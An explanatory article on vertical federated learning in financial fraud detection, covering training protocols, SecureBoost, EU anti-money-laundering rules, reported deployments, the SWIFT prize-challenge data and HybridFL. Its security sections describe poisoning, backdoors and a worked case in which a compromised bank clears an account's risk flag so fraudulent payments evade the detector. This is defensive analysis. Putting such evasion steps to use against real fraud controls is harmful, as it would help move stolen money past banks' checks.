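# Security of vertical federated learning in financial fraud detection

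## How vertical federated learning works

In vertical federated learning, several organisations that hold different information about the same people or transactions train one machine-learning model together. Each organisation keeps its own records, feeds them into a local model and sends out only the numbers that this model produces. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning*, trace federated learning to a 2016 Google proposal for millions of phones to improve a shared model, such as one that predicts the next word a user types, while the users' data stayed on the phones. Companies soon adopted the idea for collaborations among a handful of organisations, and vertical federated learning typically takes that form.

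A bank transfer shows why institutions might want to use vertical federated learning. Suppose Anna, a customer of Bank A, sends 5,000 euros to Ben at Bank B through a payment network. The network records the amount, currency and time. Bank A knows how much Anna usually sends and how many payments left her account in the past day. Bank B knows that Ben opened his account last week and that its staff have already marked it as suspicious. *HybridFL* (Khan, ten Thij et al., 2026) divides the data for an experimental fraud detector in this way. Its network also holds the labels, which show which past transfers were fraudulent.

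### Two ways of splitting the data

In the table below, each row is a transfer, each column is a group of features, and each cell shows which organisation holds that information.

| Split | Transfer | Amount, currency, time | Sender's account | Receiver's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Carla pays Dan, both at Bank A | Bank A | Bank A | Bank A |
| Horizontal | Emma pays Finn, both at Bank B | Bank B | Bank B | Bank B |
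| Vertical | Anna at Bank A pays Ben at Bank B | Payment network | Bank A | Bank B |
| Vertical | Gina at Bank A pays Hugo at Bank B | Payment network | Bank A | Bank B |

Under a horizontal split, each bank has every column, but only for its own customers, so both banks can train copies of the same model. A server combines the copies by averaging them or by taking their median, a form of robust aggregation that limits the effect of an outlier. Each bank then scores its own transfers on its own. Under a vertical split, no organisation has a complete row. Each party keeps a different piece of the model, and the parties must exchange intermediate results both to train it and to produce each score.

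Real payment traffic mixes the two, because Ben will eventually send money, and then Bank B is the sending bank. Khan and colleagues therefore give every bank two local models, one for accounts that send and one for accounts that receive, and from time to time they average each kind across the banks.

The party with the labels is the active party (some papers say task party or primary party). In the example this is the payment network, which also computes the final score. The two banks are passive parties, which supply features and hold no labels. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* that the arrangement is unequal, because the active party knows the task and the labels but never sees the others' raw data, while a passive party knows its own data but sees neither the labels nor the part of the model that makes the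 decision. Before training, the parties negotiate incentives and model design, and commit to taking part in both training and scoring.

### Matching the records

The parties must first identify which of their records belong together, a step called entity alignment. They usually use private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that shows them the identifiers they have in common and nothing about the rest. Each side therefore learns which of its customers the other side also has. Liu and colleagues describe one remedy, which works on the union of all identifiers and fills the gaps with synthetic data. It suits only two-class problems in which one class is much rarer than the other, such as fraud detection, and the extra data requires more computation.

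Payment messages are fairly easy to match to bank accounts because they carry the payer's and payee's account numbers, but routing can cause mistakes. DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*, a competition on privacy-enhancing technologies, used synthetic payment data in which a payment through two intermediary banks appears as three rows, all with the same payer and payee. The payer's account is at the sending bank in the first row, and the payee's account is at the receiving bank in the last. Matching each row separately would therefore mean looking for some accounts at intermediary banks, which don't hold them.

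Elsewhere, alignment can be much harder than the research literature usually assumes. In *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled 1,000 databases from a corpus derived from Wikidata and compared them in pairs. Of the pairs that could in principle support vertical learning, 0.2% matched in full, and 70.9% shared features but had no identical records. Wikidata tables do not represent bank ledgers well, because account numbers in ledgers are unique, so these figures are weak evidence about transfers between banks. They are more relevant when a scheme includes companies outside the banking system. Wu and colleagues mention a bank and a bitcoin company that want to detect money laundering together, but the wallets are anonymous and the two companies have no key for matching their records.

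### One round of training

Training then proceeds in rounds. The network picks a small batch of past transfers (128 at a time in the system of Khan and colleagues) and sends their identifiers to the banks. For Anna's transfer, Bank A looks up her account features, x1, and runs them through its bottom model h1, a small neural network with adjustable weights θ1. The output is an embedding, e1 = h1(x1; θ1), a list of numbers that has no obvious meaning to a human reader. Bank B does the same for Ben's account, and the network does the same for the amount, currency and time. Both banks send their embeddings to the network. There a top model f joins all the embeddings and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

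ŷ = f(e1, …, eN)

Here N is the number of parties and ŷ is the estimated likelihood of fraud. Khan and colleagues used embeddings of 16 numbers on one dataset and 64 on another. Each transfer had three embeddings, so their top model took 48 numbers as input on the first dataset and 192 on the second.

The network next compares ŷ with the true label y and computes the loss L, a measure of how wrong the score was, averaged over the batch. It works out how L would change if each number in each embedding changed slightly. These rates of change are the gradients. The network sends the gradient ∂L/∂e1 to Bank A and the corresponding gradient to Bank B, and keeps everything else. Bank A can now finish the calculation by the chain rule:

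∂L/∂θ1 = Σ (∂L/∂e1) · (∂e1/∂θ1)

The sum covers the transfers in the batch for which Bank A supplied an embedding. Bank A shifts its weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, Bank B and the network adjust theirs, and the next round begins. This improves Bank A's model without showing the bank any labels or showing the network Anna's account.

In a simple example, each embedding is a single number, and the top model adds the embeddings and uses the logistic function to convert the sum to a score between 0 and 1. If the network's own embedding is 0.2, Bank A's is 1.1 and Bank B's is −0.3, the sum is 1.0 and the score is 0.73. With the standard logarithmic loss, the gradient for each embedding is ŷ − y, the score minus the label. Each bank receives −0.27 if the transfer was fraudulent (y = 1) and +0.73 if it was legitimate (y = 0), so it can infer the label from the sign alone.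 A trainable top model obscures this pattern, but the example shows that messages can reveal private information even when they contain no raw data.

In the basic form of the protocol, embeddings and gradients travel unencrypted. Liu and colleagues rank the stronger variants by what they still expose. Homomorphic encryption, which permits arithmetic on encrypted numbers, can hide the messages between the parties, although a bank may still see the gradient of its own model for a whole batch. Secure multi-party computation, which lets parties compute a joint result while their inputs stay hidden, can conceal everything except the finished models. The strictest variant conceals those too and releases only the score. All of this is expensive. For neural networks, the cryptographic designs that Liu and colleagues review either handle shallow models only or protect a selection of the messages.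 (Decision trees are a common alternative to neural networks. The roles stay the same: each party holds part of the tree, and the active party chooses the best split from information that all parties send.)

### Scoring a new transfer

The network still needs the banks after the model is deployed. When Anna makes a payment next month, the network sends the identifier to Bank A and the receiving bank. Each bank computes a new embedding, and the top model combines these with the network's own. The top model needs all of the embeddings to produce an output, so every party to a transfer must supply one for each new transaction.

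A standard vertical model needs every party's part of a record, so it can be unavailable even when all the parties are honest. *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference* (Valdeira, Wang and Chi, 2024) gives an example with three parties, each of which has its part of a record with a probability of one half. The model can use only 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the records. Institutions in a payment system are far more reliable than that, but even if each of the three answered 99% of requests, independently of the others, about 3% of transfers would not get a proper score.

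The dependence also affects security, because Bank B helps determine the score of every transfer that its customers send or receive for as long as the system runs. A participant in horizontal federated learning influences the model during training but takes no part when another bank later scores its own payments.

### Dishonest parties and the harm they can do

The literature distinguishes two kinds of attacker. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from the messages it receives. A malicious party departs from the protocol, for example by sending false embeddings. Either kind of attacker may be an active or a passive party. A bank whose staff act in good faith also counts as malicious if a hacker controls the computer that answers the network's requests, since the network receives the same false embeddings either way.

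Encryption mainly stops participants such as Bank A from reading messages not meant for them. If a participant sends a false embedding, the protocol will still encrypt it and compute a score from it. Liu and colleagues therefore call cryptographic defences generally ineffective against backdoors, which are hidden associations that an attacker plants during training so that a chosen trigger later produces a chosen answer.

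Of the four kinds of harm, a party that is merely curious can cause only leakage. A passive party may work out the active party's labels (label inference), and the active party may reconstruct the features behind an embedding. In the running example, Bank A would learn which payments the network considers fraudulent, or the network would learn something about Ben's account that Bank B did not mean to disclose.

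Poisoning takes place during training. Ye, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability*, describe three crude forms: a party adds noise to its data, shuffles its identifiers so that one customer's embedding arrives under another's identifier, or replaces selected records with features of its choice. They consider these attacks easy to detect because the changes to the raw data are conspicuous. That may be too optimistic, as the active party never sees the raw data and has to detect any tampering from the embeddings. *HASSLE* (2025), a paper on attacks in which a participant hijacks the joint model, traces security threats in federated learning to the coordinator's inability to validate the integrity of other parties' training data.

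Manipulation at scoring time falsifies the score of a particular transfer without changing the trained model. If Bank B in the toy case sends −6 instead of −0.3 for Ben's account, the sum drops from 1.0 to −4.7 and the score from 0.73 to 0.01, so Bank B's value overrides what Bank A reports about Anna. A real top model is more complex, but Liu and colleagues cite work on inputs that override all other parties' features in much the same way. A backdoor combines poisoning with manipulation at scoring time. The attacker prepares the model during training to respond to a trigger, then presents the trigger when it wants a particular score.

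Loss of service occurs when a party withdraws or stops sending messages. Liu and colleagues class missing messages as untargeted backdoor attacks, although a network failure can also cause them. Sun, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties*, tested the effect of a party quitting. They split each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, between two parties and trained a joint model, which classified 74.53% of test pictures correctly. When the passive party quit and the active party put zeros in place of the missing embedding, accuracy fell to 51.24%, below the 62.84% the active party would have reached by training alone from the start. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to co-adaptation, in which the top model comes to rely on particular numbers from particular parties. The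 party that leaves also keeps its trained bottom model, which contains information from the active party's labels.

The drop in accuracy was measured on images split in half, which are very different from payment data, so its size should not be assumed to hold for fraud detection. The mechanism behind the drop is not specific to images, and it has known remedies. Sun and colleagues randomly omit passive parties' embeddings during training so that the top model learns to predict without them, which raised accuracy after a party left by more than eight percentage points. Valdeira and colleagues average the embeddings that arrive instead of concatenating them, so the top model can work with any subset of the parties.

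Without such a provision, the active party can do little about a participant it suspects. In horizontal learning, the server can ignore one bank's updates and continue training. But Zhao and colleagues point out that a vertical system typically has to be rebuilt from scratch if a party is excluded, so they prefer defences that reduce an attack's effect to those that only detect it.

### Measuring detection and attacks

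Accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right, is close to useless for fraud detection, although it worked well enough for pictures in ten roughly equal classes. One of the two datasets used by Khan and colleagues contains about 903 legitimate transfers for every fraudulent one. At that ratio, 90,400 transfers would include 100 fraudulent ones. A program that declares every transfer legitimate would be right 90,300 times, an accuracy of 99.89%, and catch no fraud. A detector that catches 80 of the 100 frauds and raises 200 false alarms would make 220 errors, so its accuracy would be lower, at 99.76%, even though it catches most of the fraud.

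Precision and recall describe the difference better. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 out of 280, or 29%. Recall is the share of frauds that the detector catches, here 80%. Both depend on the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. A low threshold catches more fraud and produces more false alarms. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, sums up performance over all thresholds. DrivenData used it as the official measure of detection quality in the prize challenge and computed it as

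AUPRC = Σ (Rn − Rn−1) · Pn

The formula uses a list of transfers sorted from the highest score to the lowest. Pn and Rn are the precision and recall when the detector flags the first n transfers. If the first and third transfers are the only frauds in the list, recall rises to one half at the first place, where precision is 1, and to 1 at the third, where precision is two thirds. The result is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, while a random one gives roughly the share of fraud in the data, which at 903 to 1 is about 0.001. The program that had high accuracy therefore scores poorly on this measure.

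AUPRC also falls when an attacker degrades the detector overall. It may not reveal a backdoor, because a well-made backdoor leaves the scores of ordinary transfers unchanged. For targeted attacks, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that receive the answer the attacker wants. If Bank B tampers with its embeddings for 50 fraudulent transfers and 45 of them are classified as legitimate, the rate is 90%. Zhao and colleagues also report the model's performance on its ordinary task, since an attack that ruins the model is easy to notice. In fraud detection, the rate also needs a baseline. The detector above already misses 20 of every 100 frauds, so an attack that changed nothing would appear to succeed 20% of the time.

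## Where it is used against financial fraud, and why

When a customer applies to Bank A for a loan, the bank's own records cannot show whether she already owes money to five other banks. Chen Kai, founder of the technology company Clustar, used a similar case in the trade publication DigFin to explain why lenders might train a model together. Yang (2022) raises the same problem in *Trustworthy Federated Learning* and adds a case in which the partners come from different industries. A bank has records of how people repaid their debts, a media company has data on other behavior by the same people, and the bank wants a model that uses both.

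When Anna pays Ben, who uses a different bank, her bank knows nothing about his account. It may be a mule account, which criminals use to receive stolen money and move it on. The Reserve Bank of India has been working on a national platform that would give the sending bank a risk score for the recipient before each payment goes through. Google Cloud gives a similar reason for its work with Swift, the messaging network for cross-border payments: a single institution can rarely detect a scheme that runs through several banks and countries from its own data.

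### Why institutions do not pool their records

Data-protection law and bank secrecy are both obstacles to a shared database, which would be simpler than vertical federated learning and would probably detect fraud just as well. *SecureBoost* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2019) points out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may forbid organisations to exchange personal data at all, even if the sender first adds noise to disguise individuals. Bank secrecy is a separate duty to keep a customer's affairs confidential.

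Commercial rivalry would still discourage data sharing even if the law were relaxed. In Habertürk's *Kredi başvuru sahteciliğini önlemede yapay zeka iş birliği*, an article about a Turkish project on loan-application fraud, Orkun Deniz of the credit bureau KKB says that the best decisions come from models with access to the most data. Data have therefore become a strategic asset, and their owners have grown more cautious about sharing them. Wu and colleagues expect less friction between companies in different lines of business, such as a bank and an online retailer. But in payment fraud the most useful partner is often another bank, which competes for the same customers.

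### What EU law allows

European law does permit some direct sharing. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which applies from 10 July 2027, generally forbids firms from revealing that they have reported a suspicion. Article 73 makes an exception for banks and other financial firms involved in the same transaction, if they are bound by professional secrecy and data-protection rules. Bank A and Bank B could use this exception to discuss Anna's payment to Ben.

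Article 75 goes further and lets firms form partnerships to share information. Members may exchange customers' identities, transactions, sources of funds and risk assessments where strictly necessary to check customers or report suspicions. They must first carry out a data-protection impact assessment and notify their supervisors, who verify the arrangement before it starts. They must also record every exchange. Members may share information about a reported suspicion only if the financial intelligence unit that received the report agrees.

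Several of these conditions fit a vertical fraud model poorly. Members may share information only about higher-risk customers, customers in certain listed categories, and customers whose risk a firm cannot judge without knowing more. But a vertical model needs an embedding from each bank for every transfer, including those of ordinary customers. Firms may share information generated by machine learning only if the process was under adequate human oversight, and a person can learn little from looking at an embedding. A member may not rely solely on the information it receives and must make its own assessment before acting against a customer. Article 76 also bars firms from processing data under the regulation for commercial purposes, so a partnership could not reuse its model to price loans.

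Whether these limits apply to federated learning depends on whether an embedding or an encrypted gradient counts as shared information. Article 75 does not mention the technique, and banks have little legal guidance on the question yet. The EDPB, the board of European data-protection authorities, announced on 1 July 2026 that it was working with the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority on joint guidelines for the partnerships.

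### How SecureBoost trains trees across institutions

Many financial models are collections of decision trees. A tree sorts records by a series of questions, such as whether an account is less than 30 days old, and gives each final group, or leaf, a number. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of those before it, and the score is the sum of all the trees' outputs. Cheng and colleagues designed SecureBoost to build such trees from features spread over several parties, once entity alignment is complete.

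1. The active party computes two numbers for each record i. With the usual logarithmic loss these are gi = pi − yi and hi = pi(1 − pi), where pi is the current estimate of the likelihood of fraud and yi is the label. The first number measures the error, and the second measures how quickly the error changes.
2. It encrypts both numbers and sends them to the passive parties, because the sign of gi would otherwise give away the label. The encryption scheme, Paillier, allows a party without the key to add encrypted numbers.
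3. Each passive party divides the values of each of its features into ranges. It adds up the encrypted numbers of the records in each range and returns the sums.
4. The active party decrypts the sums and calculates how much each possible question would improve the tree:

   gain = ½ [GL²/(HL + λ) + GR²/(HR + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ

G and H are the sums of gi and hi over all records at this point in the tree, and the subscripts L and R mark the records that would go left or right. The constant λ discourages extreme outputs, and γ discourages unnecessary splits. The active party picks the question with the highest gain and tells the party that owns the feature. That party stores the threshold in a private table and returns a reference number and a list of the records that go left.

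The parties repeat this until the tree reaches its maximum depth. Each leaf then receives the value −G/(H + λ), calculated from the records in that leaf.

Suppose the network is training its first tree on eight transfers, two of them fraudulent, and starts with an estimated fraud probability of 0.5 for each. Legitimate transfers have g = 0.5, fraudulent ones have g = −0.5, and all have h = 0.25. Bank B can ask whether the receiving account is new. This puts both frauds and one legitimate transfer on the left, so GL = −0.5 and HL = 0.75, and the other five legitimate transfers on the right, so GR = 2.5 and HR = 1.25. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the gain is 0.79. A question from Bank A that puts one fraud and three legitimate transfers on each side has a gain of −0.17, so the network chooses Bank B's. The left leaf receives 0.29 and the right leaf −1.11, which changes the estimated fraud probability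 from 0.5 to 0.57 for transfers on the left and 0.25 for those on the right.

To score a new transfer, the network follows the tree from the top. When it reaches Bank B's question, it sends Bank B the reference number. Bank B looks up the threshold and tells the network whether to go left or right, without revealing the account's age.

Because sums computed under Paillier encryption are exact, the parties get the same trees as they would by running the standard program XGBoost on pooled data with the same settings. Cheng and colleagues call this property lossless. They tested the method on two public credit datasets, of 150,000 and 30,000 records, each split in half by feature. Both datasets concern the risk that borrowers will default and contain no payment fraud.

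Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge leaks. The active party learns which records go left or right at each split, as well as the decrypted sums for every candidate split. The passive parties can learn something about the labels, since records that end up in the same leaf usually belong to the same class. To reduce this leakage, the active party can build the first tree from its own features alone, so that the others see only what that tree did not explain. With this change, the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter, fell only from 0.846 to 0.842 on the larger dataset and from 0.770 to 0.768 on the smaller one. However, part of the proof that the change reduces leakage assumes equal numbers of positive and negative cases, whereas fraud data are heavily imbalanced.

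*Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (2024) lists the unprotected leaves as a remaining weakness and says the stronger cryptographic remedies need so many resources that they are hard to use in practice. A malicious Bank B could also return false sums, or answer "right" for an account that belongs on the left, and the protocol would give the network no way to check.

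### The record of use

SecureBoost is part of FATE, an open-source platform that the Chinese online bank WeBank released in 2019. FATE is the usual example of vertical federated learning in industry. The table lists it with other projects that apply, or could apply, federated learning to financial fraud.

| Project | Split | Stage | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATE, WeBank | Supports both | Production software, but no named fraud system | Its developers |
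| Fed-FEARE, a Chinese financial group | Supports both | In production | Its developers |
| Swift and 13 banks | Undisclosed, probably horizontal | Experiment on artificial data | Swift |
| NVIDIA and three banks | Horizontal | Simulation on artificial data | The companies' researchers |
| NPCI and four Indian banks | Undisclosed | Pilot | NPCI's chief risk officer |
| KKB and five Turkish banks | Undisclosed | Agreement signed, models still to come | The project partners |

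In *FATE*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2021) describe the platform as production-oriented and say its community includes more than 300 companies and 100 universities. That community includes mailing-list and WeChat subscribers, so the figure doesn't show how many companies run a joint model. For finance, they cite a WeBank website and a paper on credit scoring but name no bank that uses FATE against fraud. Their security analysis assumes all parties are honest-but-curious, so it doesn't cover the false answers described above.

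The same paper shows how much encryption can slow training. One training iteration for boosted trees on 100,000 records took 6 seconds with ordinary software and 206 seconds with the distributed version of FATE. At ten million records the times were similar (1,170 seconds against 1,112) because FATE could spread the work over many processors. *SecureBoost+* (2021) presents a faster successor and claims that large real-world models can now be trained in reasonable time. Speed may therefore be a smaller obstacle than it was, at least for tree models.

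Li, Zheng and colleagues (2020) make the most direct claim of production use against fraud in *A Federated F-score Based Ensemble Model for Automatic Rule Extraction*. Their system, Fed-FEARE, uses trees to extract rules from several organisations' data, split either vertically or horizontally. They report that a nationwide Chinese financial holdings group already uses it for anti-fraud work and marketing. In the abstract, they do not name the group or its partners, or specify which split the anti-fraud application uses. All four researchers also co-wrote the credit-scoring paper that Liu, Fan and colleagues cite, so the two Chinese claims are not fully independent.

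Swift's own experiments seem to have used a horizontal system, although Swift is the obvious candidate for a vertical one because it carries the payment messages while the banks hold the accounts. Swift (2025) reports that 13 banks each trained a model locally in trials that used ten million artificial transactions in all. The joint model was "twice as effective" at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data, though the announcement does not define the measure. PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training* lists a central server, a client program at each bank, secure aggregation of the results and a single global model. These are the usual components of a horizontal system. Swift said in September 2025 that it intended to use real transactions in a second phase.

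Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY and Royal Bank of Canada, also chose a horizontal split. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* describes their simulation of five banks, each of which saw different types of fraud. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. Models trained by one bank alone averaged 0.643, compared with 0.903 for the federated model and 0.925 for a model trained on pooled data. They used neural networks because a server can average the weights of several networks but cannot average trees. SecureBoost avoids this problem because the parties build one tree together. Roth and colleagues assumed honest participants and think such a system must be tested on real transactions before any bank puts it into production.

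The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's retail payment systems, started a trial with four banks, according to its chief risk officer (The New Indian Express, 2025). The banks share insights from their fraud detectors, and NPCI compares risk scores with them so that both sides can improve their models. NPCI and the banks hold different information about the same payments, as in a vertical split, but comparing finished scores is not the same as training one model together.

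It is unclear whether the trial has grown. In July 2026 a member of the upper house of India's parliament asked the government about an NPCI pilot and any plans to extend it. TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026) reproduces the finance ministry's reply, which mentions neither federated learning nor an extension. The reply describes a mule-account detector at 29 banks, a monitoring service that NPCI offers to all banks, and a pilot of the central bank's new platform, in which seven banks share data to train models.

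The Turkish project is at an earlier stage. KKB and an artificial-intelligence centre at Koç University have signed an agreement to develop fraud models with five banks, whose data will stay on their own premises. According to Habertürk, the partners plan to test the approach on real bank data, assess privacy-protection methods, and judge whether federated learning is practical in finance. Each bank is to contribute to a common model, which would suit a horizontal split, but the partners have not specified how the data will be split.

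### How much deployment the evidence supports

Wu and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that "very few" vertical systems had reached real-world use, and concluded that the algorithms were not ready for widespread deployment. They based the first claim on two earlier surveys, a 2022 review by Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik and the 2024 survey by Ye and colleagues, rather than on their own count of systems. Still, the admission is more credible because one of them works at WeBank, which has good reason to want its platform to look successful. Wu and colleagues add that a single unresolved privacy risk can stop a project in a strictly regulated industry.

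Developers' claims that the software is widely used are compatible with this finding about deployments. The 2024 paper on tuning SecureBoost calls the algorithm "widely used", which could be true of researchers and companies trying it out even if few banks rely on it to stop fraudulent payments. Credit scoring also differs from payment fraud detection because a lender can wait for a partner's answer while it considers an application, whereas a payment system may need an answer from every party before the money moves.

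It is therefore unproven that vertical federated learning is widely deployed against financial fraud. Fed-FEARE may be in production use, but outsiders cannot check this, and no other project in the table is confirmed to be a vertical fraud detector in live operation. Banks may be running some systems without announcing them, since public descriptions of their defences would also inform criminals.

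## A payment network and its banks: the SWIFT test data

Outsiders cannot inspect a live fraud detector of this kind, so researchers test their designs on artificial payments. Two of the systems described below, including HybridFL, use data that Swift generated for a competition that the US and UK governments held in 2022 and 2023.

### The prize challenge

The competition had one track on financial crime and another on forecasting pandemics. In the financial crime track, teams had to train a model to find anomalous payments without Swift or the banks sharing their records. NIST, the US standards agency, ran the American half with the National Science Foundation. Under NIST's *Competition Rules* (2022), "blue teams" built the systems and "red teams" attacked the best of them. DrivenData, which administered the American half, listed $675,000 in prizes for it, including $120,000 for the red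 teams.

*Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief* (Innovate UK Business Connect, 2022) describes two tables with about four million rows in total. The first covers roughly a month of payments among 50 institutions. Each row gives the amount, currency and time of one payment between banks, the names, addresses and account numbers of the payer and payee, and a label that marks the payment as anomalous or normal. The second table lists the accounts at the banks, with each holder's name and address and a code called a flag. Code 00 means that there is nothing to report, and the other codes mark anything unusual, such as 01 for a closed account, 03 for one opened recently, 05 for one under monitoring and 07 for a frozen one.

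One node represents Swift and holds the payments. One to ten other nodes hold the accounts, and neither side can access the other's table. In the running example, only Bank B knows that Ben's account has code 03 or 05.

The data are a poor guide to how much fraud such a system would catch. Swift drew the values from simple statistical distributions and copied nothing from its real traffic. The label covers any abnormal payment, such as one with an odd amount or an unusual time, whether or not anyone has confirmed a fraud. The organisers also caution that real banks may use different flags and weigh them differently. A good score therefore shows that a model can recover patterns that the data's designers put there.

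### What the red teams attacked

The organisers told teams to plan for participants ranging from honest-but-curious to malicious. They trusted the institutions themselves, but noted that a bank might outsource its computing to an untrusted cloud provider, or that outsiders might compromise one or more banks. Most fraud detection designs address a narrower range of attackers.

The organisers' list of harms was much narrower, covering only the disclosure of private information. Teams had to consider membership inference, in which an attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data, and attribute inference, in which the attacker works out a missing detail of a record. If a hacker made Bank B report a frozen account as normal, the system could let a fraudulent payment through without disclosing anything, and so without failing the organisers' test.

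The marking scheme had the same emphasis. Privacy was worth 35 points out of 100, accuracy and efficiency 20 each, usability and innovation 10 each, and adaptability 5. A system earned no points specifically for working properly when a participant lied. DrivenData asked the British teams to report AUPRC at three levels of privacy. Teams could define these by the parameter ε of differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and the suggested levels were about 0, 1 and 5. DrivenData did not ask for a comparable figure on false inputs, such as an attack success rate.

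NIST also scored the red teams' attacks on privacy, giving up to 40 points out of 100 for how completely an attack broke or tested a system's privacy claims, 30 for realism, 20 for how well the attack would carry over to other systems, and 10 for novelty. Each team received the source code of up to five systems and had from 13 to 28 February 2023 to attack them. In its report on each system, the team had to describe the privacy claims it was testing. The British red teams had the same task, which was to "develop and conduct privacy attacks", according to DrivenData's *Problem Description*.

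It is unclear whether any red team tested false inputs from a bank. The rules did not forbid it, and a team might have sent false inputs to extract data. But the published evidence suggests that the teams focused on attacking privacy. In SRI Lab's *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs*, one red team describes looking for flaws that could lead to privacy concerns and gives its own data-leakage attack, TabLeak, as an example. Red teams had to sign non-disclosure agreements, so some tests may never have become public.

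The test environment also made reading messages easier than changing them. DrivenData simulated each group of institutions on a single machine and recorded the messages between them for the red teams. A team could try to learn something from these recordings, but it would have had to run the system again with a changed message to find out what a false one would do. A high place in the competition is therefore evidence that a system protects privacy, but not that it can withstand a dishonest bank.

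### HybridFL on the SWIFT data

In HybridFL, which Khan and colleagues published in February 2026, each bank has separate models, or encoders, for sending and receiving accounts. When Anna pays Ben, Bank B runs its receiver encoder on figures for the money arriving in his account. When Ben later pays someone else, the bank runs its sender encoder on figures for the money leaving it. Khan and colleagues keep the encoders separate because outgoing and incoming payments carry different warning signs, which a single encoder might fail to distinguish.

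Without the averaging across banks at the end of each round, each bank's encoders would diverge from those of the other banks. The top model might then receive quite different embeddings for two similar accounts at different banks.

Fraud is so rare in the SWIFT data that only about 13% of training batches, each with 128 transfers, can be expected to contain any. Khan and colleagues therefore use focal loss, which gives more weight to rare cases and to cases that the model gets badly wrong. In its standard form, with their settings, the loss for a fraudulent transfer with score ŷ is

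L = −0.99 · (1 − ŷ)² · log ŷ

A fraud that the model scores at 0.1 adds about 1.85 to the loss, while one scored at 0.9 adds about 0.001. Legitimate transfers have a weighting factor of 0.01, compared with 0.99 for frauds. Training thus concentrates on the frauds that the model still misses, though the uneven weights may also make fraudulent transfers easier to recognise from the gradients that the banks receive.

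The experiment used 10 banks and 810,563 transfers, with 903 legitimate transfers for each fraudulent one. Khan and colleagues compared HybridFL with two other models, one trained on the network's data alone and the other on all the data in one place.

| Model | Precision | Recall | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| HybridFL | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Pooled data | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

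A separate test set contained 500,000 transfers. If fraud was equally rare there, about 550 of them were fraudulent. The network alone would have caught about 105 of these, HybridFL about 415 and the pooled model about 450. HybridFL would also have raised about 36 false alarms.

The recall figures probably exaggerate what the network loses without the banks. All three models raised an alarm at a score of 0.5, and at that threshold the network's own model raised so few alarms that practically all of them were correct. The network could catch more fraud by lowering the threshold, and the model's AUPRC shows how much room there is to do so. The first 19% of frauds can account for at most 0.19 of the area under the curve, so the other 0.46 must come from the remaining 81%, at an average precision of about 0.57. By AUPRC, which does not depend on the threshold, HybridFL closes about two-thirds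 of the gap between the network alone and the pooled data.

Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 63,330 transfers between two banks, generated by the money-laundering simulator AMLSim. AUPRC was 0.53 for the network alone, 0.80 for HybridFL and 0.91 for pooled data. They give the ratio of fraudulent to legitimate transfers as 70 to 30, but this is probably reversed, because with 70% fraud a random ranking would score about 0.70, well above the network's own model. Even with 30% fraud, the AMLSim data resemble real payment traffic much less than the SWIFT data do.

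### What the network cannot check

The gain in recall comes from information that the banks hold and report. For the SWIFT experiment, Khan and colleagues gave the network the amount, the currency and the number of banks in the payment chain. They gave the banks the risk flags, indicators for new and suspicious accounts, and several measures of account activity, such as the number of payments sent or received, their average size and their pace over the past 24 hours. They did not test how much each feature contributes.

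A payment network could in principle check some of these features. The competition's account table has no payment history, so Khan and colleagues probably calculated the activity measures from the payment table, which belongs to Swift in the competition. A real network could do the same for the payments it carries, although a bank also sees transfers that go through other channels. Some of the improvement from 0.65 to 0.78 might then be possible without the banks' help.

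Bank B uses its own records and its staff's judgement to decide whether to put Ben's account under monitoring, so the network has nothing to compare the flag with. In HybridFL, the network never sees the flag. It receives 64 numbers in which the encoder has mixed the flag with its other inputs, so the network cannot directly check the activity measures either.

Suppose a hacker has taken over Bank B's computer and wants payments to Ben to go through. He does not need to understand the encoder or the top model. He can change the flag on Ben's account from 05 to 00, clear the indicator for suspicious accounts and let the encoder run as usual. The embedding is then exactly what an honest bank would send for an unflagged account with the same activity. A defence that looks for abnormal embeddings has nothing abnormal to find. (An attacker who controls the embedding itself can choose any numbers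 he likes, which gives him more power over the score but may also make him easier to detect.)

Even if the network noticed that Bank B rarely flagged accounts that later turned out to be fraudulent, it could not be sure why. Banks differ in how much risk they accept, as the competition's organisers observed, so a compromised bank can look much like a lenient one.

False flags could also affect training. If each of the ten banks had an equal share of the senders and of the receivers, and customers paid one another at random, a single bank would supply at least one embedding for 19% of all transfers, including about 170 of the roughly 900 frauds in the data. If the bank removed the flags from those accounts, the top model would train on many frauds involving apparently clean accounts and might learn to rely less on flags from any bank. Khan and colleagues assumed accurate data throughout, so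 their results do not show how large this effect would be.

### Every message in HybridFL

The table below lists the messages that the parties exchange in HybridFL. Training uses all of them, and scoring a new transfer uses only the first three.

| Message | Sender and recipient | What it could reveal | What the sender could falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers of the transfers and accounts | Network to both banks | Which of a bank's customers are in the training data | The network could ask about accounts that it has no need to score |
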